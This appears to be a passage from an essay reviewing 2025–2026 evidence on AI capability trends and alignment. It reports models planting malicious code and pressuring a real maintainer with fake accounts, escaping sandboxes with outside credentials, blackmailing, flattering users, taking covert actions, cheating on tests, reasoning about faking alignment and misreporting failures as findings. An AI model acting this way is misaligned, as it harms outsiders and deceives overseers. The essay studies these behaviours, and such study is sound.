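These tasks are also becoming less useful, because the current set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) warned in March that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

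METR published an update with much longer tasks in November 2026. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

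Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had found the same rate and predicted that it would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing budgets. The reasoning is sound, because a developer that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by raising its total budget by 9%, while one that spends half would need a total budget five and a half times as large. By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures.

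AI has also solved problems that people had failed to solve for years, which is evidence of progress that doesn't depend on worn-out tests. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. OpenAI's AI produced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version.

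### Work that calls for judgment

Progress is easier to see in proofs and programs, which a computer can check, than in other work. METR's November update included tasks that had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who along with Narayanan would give speculative risks less weight, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

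Epoch ran a more direct test. It gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand, as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They call that a failed task because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake.

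In one of those mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, though its own setup had caused them.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The all-or-nothing standard makes sense to an employer, but it can hide progress, since a model that rises from 65% to 82% still counts as failing every task. The testing also leaves out tasks that AI has already taken over. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

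Paid freelance work shows a similar pattern of low but rising success. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an AI's work on a real project is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. AI is much further along in coding. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its staff could think of and placed it in a new class of fully capable AI engineers.

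In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the strongest recent case that the headline measures are misleading. He compares task lengths from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Much of that gap comes from the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR times them using people new to the work, who take longer than experienced staff. It has warned that models do worse on messier tasks. Both measures could also be growing rapidly despite a large gap between them. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. Four months at one company is a short record, but a slowdown there would matter more than one on a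 public test, because AI would have to take over the work of OpenAI's researchers before it could speed up its own development.

### How far forecasts moved

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called AGI before 2029 "substantially less likely" than he had thought. He had earlier seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the 50% time horizon to 8 hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He thought progress had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not by much. He later explained that most of the change in his forecast came from the year as a whole, and that GPT-5's release had only prompted him to write it up.

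The shortfall from 8 hours is a little under two doublings. That is about a year of progress at the pace METR had long estimated, one doubling every seven months, or about seven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

The assumed pace makes a larger difference over longer periods. One of Greenblatt's milestones was 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month. GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is about 400 times as long, or between eight and nine doublings. Models would reach the milestone in mid-2028 if each doubling took four months, and in August 2030 if each took seven. A release slightly below expectations matters much less than evidence about which rate will last.

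Greenblatt judged the milestone unlikely by the start of 2028. He saw a reasonable case that the year's evidence should raise the chance of fully automated AI research by 2033, because a steady trend is safer to extrapolate. But he gave more weight to the lack of unusually fast progress. The same year of data can therefore make very early dates less likely and somewhat later dates more likely.

Forecasts of faster growth did worse. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of AI rapidly automating its own development, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the best score was 75%. Another noted that the scenario's curve for task length reached 4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year, almost ten times GPT-5's result, and called this strong evidence against the curve. Both commenters compared results with forecasts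 made beforehand, which the general complaint that AI had hit a wall did not do.

### Computing power and the years after 2030

Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. Newer chips have partly offset the slowdown for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold.

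Slower growth in computing power has not yet slowed gains in AI capability. Scores on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year among older, non-reasoning models and 14 among reasoning models, while growth in new computing capacity fell by more than half over roughly the same period. Better training methods and more computing power per answer made up for the slowdown.

Many forecasters doubt that this can continue for long after 2030. Spending that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, and investors, chip factories and power stations could not keep up. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the possible bottlenecks up to 2030 and found that developers could probably overcome each one. The argument is therefore that AI will either reach a transformative level by about 2030 or slow down considerably.

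Suppose the next major advance needs 100 times as much computing power as today's best models. Reaching that level would take five years if the available power grows 2.5-fold a year, but almost 21 years if growth falls to 25% a year.

This gives a stall before 2030 an unusually large effect on forecasts. A forecaster might put the chance of dangerous capability by the end of 2030 at 40% and, if it has not arrived by then, at 3% in each later year. The median date, by which arrival is as likely as not, is then the end of 2036. If 2030 ends without dangerous capability, the median moves to about 2053. Four years without it delay the median by 17 years because progress was most likely in that period. A collapse in AI investment would have a similar effect because the years of slow progress would start sooner.

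The argument would fail if AI sped up research enough to make up for scarcer computing power. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If that is right and continues, progress need not be slow after 2030. The argument could also fail if a new method needed far less computing power than the present one, but nobody can say when such a method might arrive.

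### What a stall would leave in place

A lasting plateau would weaken the premise about timing, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether alignment methods will work on more capable systems, because there would be no such systems to test them on. If progress later resumed, people would face the same question with whatever preparation they had made in the meantime.

A stall also wouldn't remove dangers that already exist. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, used published security fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help. Each attack cost about $1,000 and was ready before the fixes would have reached users. Even if no better model ever appeared, people could still copy this one, and new chips would make it cheaper to run.

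Someone can doubt an early date for powerful AI and still think society should prepare more for it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, but also wrote that society was "massively underpreparing" for the risks of such systems.

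## Do alignment methods that keep working show that the problem is easier than feared?

Alignment methods that keep working are evidence that the problem is easier than the most pessimistic accounts suggest, at least while people can still check what AI systems do. In 2025, measured misbehavior fell even as developers expanded the kind of training that had worried researchers most. The 2026 evidence is harder to interpret. During a government test, a leading model tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. Its successors behave better in similar tests, but they also suspect far more often that they are being tested.

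### Automated auditing and the improvement of 2025

Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, describes this progress in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He initially worried about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. A model that learns to complete long tasks this way might also learn to gather resources or avoid interference, since both help with almost any task, and to hide this from its developers. Companies were about to do much more of this training, and nobody knew whether their alignment methods would still work.

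The early signs were poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, though Anthropic removed most of that behavior before release. Leike grew nervous enough to write an internal memo about these problems, which he now says looks wrong in hindsight.

His main evidence comes from automated auditing. An auditor model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, or a shutdown that the model under test can prevent only by harming people. The auditor then tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and a judge model grades the transcript. A developer can run the same procedure on successive models and compare the results.

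By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and Leike considers GPT-5.2 about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. Fixed tests and users' impressions also suggested that alignment had improved. Much of the improvement came from simple interventions, including extra training data that nearly eliminated blackmail and similar behavior in Anthropic's tests.

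This is real evidence, because if more reinforcement learning reliably made models deceptive, misbehavior should have risen over those six months, and it fell. But an audit can find only the faults that the auditor model provokes and the judge model recognizes. Anthropic also used the audits to guide its training, so better scores are weaker evidence about behavior the audits don't cover. Leike himself calls auditing very imperfect, though the best measure available.

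Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, sees the same trend in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). The graphs are "fake" because he drew them from intuition, so they are informed opinion rather than new data. He thinks more capable models are better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But he doesn't think alignment is improving fast enough to match the higher stakes, and he lists dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to hostile users among the unsolved problems.

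A model can therefore become more reliable and more dangerous at the same time. Suppose the chance of a serious failure on each task halves in a year, while the harm from a typical failure triples because people now trust the model with more important work. The expected harm per task then rises by half.

### Why human text might supply human values

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, goes further than either of them in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (November 2025). He argues that models already pursue what their developers intend, and that current tools will probably be enough to keep this true as models improve. He says he is fairly but not fully convinced.

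Garriga-Alonso's explanation begins with pretraining, a model's initial training. To predict what people write, a model has to learn how they judge actions, including which ones they consider cruel or dishonest. Later training then only has to push the model toward good behavior it can already recognize and imitate. He calls this good behavior an attractor, a state that training tends to move toward from many starting points, so small errors need not grow.

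Barnett and colleagues support part of this account by rejecting a comparison between training and natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from evolution that people would enjoy ice cream, and that a trained AI's motives will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could shape behavior only through the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every value in the network. They think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

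Garriga-Alonso also has an innocent explanation for some well-known experiments. In one, a model managing investments received a tip about a secret merger while its colleagues pressed it for results, and it traded on the tip illegally. He thinks the model inferred that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. The rate of such trading fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. This strong response to instructions looks more like overeagerness to please than scheming.

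An obvious objection is that models behave well only because they are too weak to seize power. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to keep a plot out of their written reasoning, and nobody has seen them plotting a takeover there. This was a good argument about 2025 models, but it is less convincing for newer ones because UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

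### Emergent misalignment

Pretraining also teaches models how bad people behave. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant added security flaws to a user's program without saying so. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI. Afterward the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by recommending that AI enslave humanity or by giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behavior that results from narrow bad training.

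In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code to use in a security class. The model learned to write the same flaws, but its other behavior stayed normal, so the code alone did not cause the change. A likely explanation is that secretly sabotaging a user fits a malicious character, and training strengthened that character as a whole.

The effect also appears when nobody sets out to teach bad behavior. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model became misaligned more broadly after it learned to cheat in realistic coding exercises. Garriga-Alonso notes that telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable weakened the effect, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad. Anthropic also found that after ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved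 when it worked on tasks by itself.

These experiments support the idea that models learn values in bundles. Developers who reward honesty may therefore get some kindness with it, but a mistake in one part of training can also spread. For alignment by default to work, a model has to know what good behavior is, and training has to strengthen the right character, including in exercises that reward cheating. Leike adds that because models are so easy to steer, it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. Where anyone can download and retrain a model, easy steering also helps people with bad intentions.

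### The attack during a British government test

The most serious evidence against the optimists comes from July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Its *Incident Report* says it ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5, which leaves one among the other 79.

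In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have believed they were part of the simulation.

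Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident. During a long task, software periodically summarizes a model's earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. Then they either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

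With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

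Information about the victim made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked, but an explicit prohibition cut the rate from 100% to 12%. (With only 25 runs, the true rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.) The large effect of a clear instruction partly fits Garriga-Alonso's view that models do what they think people want. The results fit much less well with the idea that values from human text will guide a model when its instructions don't cover a situation, because Mythos 5 could recognize that the attack was wrong but this did not affect what it did.

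The model often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain the errors. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

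They also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. In each one, a model had already failed several times at a permitted task and could attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
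| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored the same, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack if the obstacles disappeared. This may also partly explain why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. In these scenarios, greater ability brought better alignment only in Anthropic's later models.

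The scenarios test what models do when the permitted route is blocked and an outsider looks like a way around it, so 60% is not the rate of attacks in ordinary use. After four other incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched a large collection of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result depends on Claude's judgment, but it suggests that serious attacks are rare.

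### When models know they may be in a test

The attack rate of Anthropic's models fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit this improvement to better alignment, because the newer models also showed much more evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognized they might be in a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs in the new scenarios. When researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, much less often than its successors.

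The figure was even higher in December 2026, when UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 100 runs but suspects a test in 96 of them. The other four runs rule out very little on their own, because a model that failed half the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all four. The 96 runs add some evidence, but they add less the more often a badly aligned model would also behave well in them.

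Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks its environment is fake may attack more freely than it would in the real world, so Astra's 32% attack rate could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 dismissed real people as simulated and attacked them.

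Anthropic's earlier work on Opus 4.5 provides the best evidence that awareness of being tested does not explain all of the improvement in alignment. During development, researchers found a set of training data that was making the model much more aware of tests, and removed it. Leike reports that the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding bad behavior, reducing it should have exposed more. Anthropic concluded that awareness had some effect, but a minor one compared with the real improvement. The removed data may have affected the model in other ways, though, and a finding about a 2025 model may not hold for one that suspects a test almost every time.

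### Why METR thought the risk was low

The risk of catastrophe can also be low for reasons other than good alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from misalignment in the company's models is low, partly because the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and partly because experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

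METR assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

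The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review's conclusion matters for early preparation because models' limited ability protects people only until more capable models arrive, whereas good alignment could last. If METR is right, several years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that alignment is easy. S.K. made a similar argument about the absence of takeover attempts.

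### Success with work that people can still check

Current alignment methods depend on people's ability to tell good work from bad. When a model cheats on a programming task, an engineer can find the cheat and train the next version to avoid it. Once models do work that no person understands, developers could end up rewarding whatever looks right, including mistakes and deceptions too subtle to notice. On this objection, a long record of success with checkable work is weak evidence about what happens later. Leike accepts much of this. He writes that alignment research is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce, and that aligning superintelligence remains an unsolved problem.

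Barak seems to disagree about the current situation. He thinks AI has arguably passed the point where human supervision alone can keep it safe, and he considers it very good news that alignment has kept improving anyway. The disagreement may be partly about what supervision means. Models now produce far more work than people can read, so developers use other models to check it, but a person who took the time could still follow most of it. Progress under those conditions shows that AI can help with the volume of checking, but not yet that it can replace human judgment on work people can't understand.

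However, some work beyond human ability is easy to check. For example, people would need a very long time to read OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, but a computer can verify each step. It is harder to judge whether a research plan is wise or a new model is safe to release, because there is no such mechanical check. Leike calls these "hard fuzzy tasks" and says his team spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise them but made little progress.

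He hopes to get around the problem by building an AI system that is as good at alignment research as people, and trustworthy enough to do it. People could still follow its work, and it could then help align its more capable successors. Garriga-Alonso likewise expects each aligned model to help supervise the next. The step from one model to the next is small, so methods that worked last time have a good chance of working again.

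Even if each new model is likely to stay aligned, a long series of them may not. If each has a 95% chance of staying aligned and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per model, it is about 90%. People can improve these odds by noticing a failure and going back a step, as they have done so far. That becomes harder if the model doing the checking has the same fault as the model it checks, a problem raised by a reader of Leike's post. Copies of one model, or several closely related models, may all miss the same thing, whereas human researchers make different mistakes and criticize one another's work.

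The plan also needs models with good research judgment. Leike expects small improvements to lead to a human-level alignment researcher, and says that Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. But models designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that they still lack this judgment. Barak doesn't expect AI to solve alignment by itself, and points out that companies will keep using models for more important work in the meantime.

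The objection weakens the evidence from past success but does not eliminate it. If present methods had failed even on work that people can check, there would be little hope for harder work. Much stronger evidence, in either direction, will come once models routinely do work that people cannot follow.

### The coworker's cookies

Some people who worry about AI suspect that well-behaved models are already hiding other motives. Barnett and colleagues respond by comparing such a model to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be generous or could be trying to poison everyone, and most of the goals that might lead someone to share cookies are not generous. But nobody takes the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot, and Barnett and colleagues think people should treat suspicions about AI the same way.

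In this example, people eat the cookies because they know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. The cookies themselves are no reassurance, since a poisoner would bring them too. People have no such experience with AI systems more capable than themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a model, unlike the coworker, has been trained again and again until it sounds friendly, so its friendly words are weak evidence about what drives it.

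Even so, Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for specific evidence. The claim that a model has a secret long-term plan to take over the world is detailed, and being possible does not make it likely. The July incident does not provide that evidence, because Mythos 5 discussed its attack in its written reasoning and the best available explanation is an excessive drive to finish its task.

But the incident also shows that a model can harm people without secretly hating them. Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the maintainer when asked, but attacked him anyway during a difficult task. So millions of pleasant conversations with a model are weaker evidence of how it will behave on long tasks than the comparison with a coworker implies.

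### A result that would count as robust generalization

Generalization means that a trained behavior continues in situations, or at levels of ability, that the training did not cover. To test it, a developer could choose its alignment methods in advance and apply them unchanged to its next two generations of models. If the developer corrected faults between the tests, a good result would show only that it could fix faults it had already seen. Outside evaluators would design the test scenarios and keep them secret until the models were finished.

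The scenarios would include long tasks in which the permitted route fails and a harmful shortcut is easy, so that practical obstacles could not explain a model's good behavior. Others would involve work that the model's supervisors, both people and weaker models, could not judge. The evaluators would need another way to know the right answer, such as hiding a flaw in the material or holding a computer-checked solution. They could then see whether the model was honest about problems its supervisors could not find.

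Evaluators would count only runs in which neither the model's written reasoning nor measurements of its internal activity showed suspicion of a test. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 such runs without a serious violation would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.1%. If the model suspected a test 96% of the time, evaluators would need about 75,000 runs to get 3,000 that count. They should also deliberately reduce the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, and check that its behavior gets no worse.

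Suppose models from several developers passed this test in both generations, and this had a 90% chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Someone who started with a 50% estimate that alignment is hard should then lower it to about 18%, compared with 40% after the single success in the earlier example. A failure should instead raise the estimate from 50% to about 89%.

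## What do cheap fixes for observed misbehavior prove?

Easy fixes prove that developers can quickly reduce many of the faults they notice. This weakens the claim that problems in AI systems will be slow or difficult to repair, but it provides little evidence about faults nobody has noticed yet. In several well-known repairs, misbehavior fell by more than 90% on the tests developers were watching, but by much less, or not at all, on other tests.

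### Blackmail

Anthropic's fix for the blackmail problem is the best documented. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces most of the problem to a gap in training. The examples that taught Claude 4 models to behave safely were nearly all conversations, whereas the blackmail test gave the model an email account and left it to act alone. The researchers think that a model in such an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about AI turning on people. One clue was that Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

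They then added various kinds of examples to Claude Sonnet 4's training. The table shows how often it misbehaved afterward, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

| Examples added to training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
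| The model resists and reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of resisting with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The advice examples worked best for their size, even though the user faces the temptation in them and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens is about as much text as two dozen novels, which is tiny for AI training. Leike credits Kutasov with most of the work. Finding the right examples was harder than using them. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of 1%.

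Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that such misbehavior has stayed at essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which was released shortly after Sonnet 4.5, had a perfect score on the test. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did, so its near-zero score made the repair look more complete than it was.

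### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter people, confirm their doubts and encourage anger or impulsive decisions, and fixed the problem within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognized the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

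OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before release, automated test results looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

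OpenAI did not include a sycophancy test in its pre-release checks, so its account contains no sycophancy rates from before and after the repair. The rollback removed this version of the fault, but a later update trained on similar ratings could bring it back. To prevent that, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when users liked the model.

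### Training against covert actions

A few months later, OpenAI tried to fix a fault that is harder to see. With Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, it measured how often models took covert actions, meaning they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. The researchers then trained versions of two models to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles included never deceiving anyone, reporting violations, and assuming that a doubtful action was forbidden.

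OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These rates come from 26 evaluations that other researchers built separately to differ from the training exercises. That makes the result much stronger than a good score on familiar tasks.

The training worked less well on conversations chosen to resemble real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. In these conversations, a model might say it had fixed a user's code when it had not. OpenAI measured deception differently here, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why this one was smaller.

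The thirtyfold improvement may have come partly from the trained models being more likely to realize they were being tested. Covert actions increased when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

### Cheating that stops spreading

Anthropic's simplest fix was a single line of text, which it tried in its November 2025 experiment on cheating in coding exercises. The model also misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research. Even when researchers just asked what its goals were, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

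The researchers then repeated the training with an added line telling the model that cheating was welcome. It cheated as much as before, but its other misbehavior fell to the level of a model that had never learned to cheat. A milder line worked equally well, in which they told the model only that the task was to make the grading script pass. Anthropic has since used this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

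Inoculation prompting stops cheating from spreading into other behavior but doesn't stop the cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that still often cheat on tests of their work and sometimes do so even when told not to.

The wider misbehavior may also survive where ordinary tests don't reveal it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful examples and tried three repairs: mixing in good examples, adding good examples afterward, and inoculation prompting. The repaired models did well on standard questions. The researchers then changed the questions to resemble the harmful training data.

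In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code examples and 10% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When researchers asked the same questions but told it to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%. The model had learned to misbehave in response to a cue that the standard questions didn't contain.

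Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Harmless instructions could bring the misbehavior back if they were worded like the inoculation prompt, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but persisted when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Both conditions are probably closer to how Anthropic trains Claude. Researchers at Anthropic also found that longer training sometimes made inoculation prompting less effective.

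These experiments were small and artificial, and the repairs usually reduced misbehavior even when the cues were present. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a score of zero on standard questions as proof that the fault is gone.

### Reaching outside the sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment meant to stop a model from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened one. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while two recent models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, had done so in 3.1% and 3.3%.

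It is hard to say what fixed this fault or how much effort the fix took. Anthropic looked for the cause of a closely related problem after a configuration error let models in several cybersecurity exercises reach the real internet, where they attacked outside systems. Mythos 5 had kept finding reasons to believe that these systems were simulated. Anthropic found no definitive root cause for this biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it on a separate test. That change may explain part of the improvement in newer models.

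The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the test. In UK AISI's scenarios, attacks were about 200 times rarer with Mythos 5.1 than with Mythos 5. When Anthropic re-created one of its own incidents as an exercise with no permitted solution, the rate of severely harmful actions fell only from about 80% to about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30% is, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right. But someone who saw only UK AISI's result would think Anthropic had almost eliminated the problem.

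### The model that OpenAI shelved

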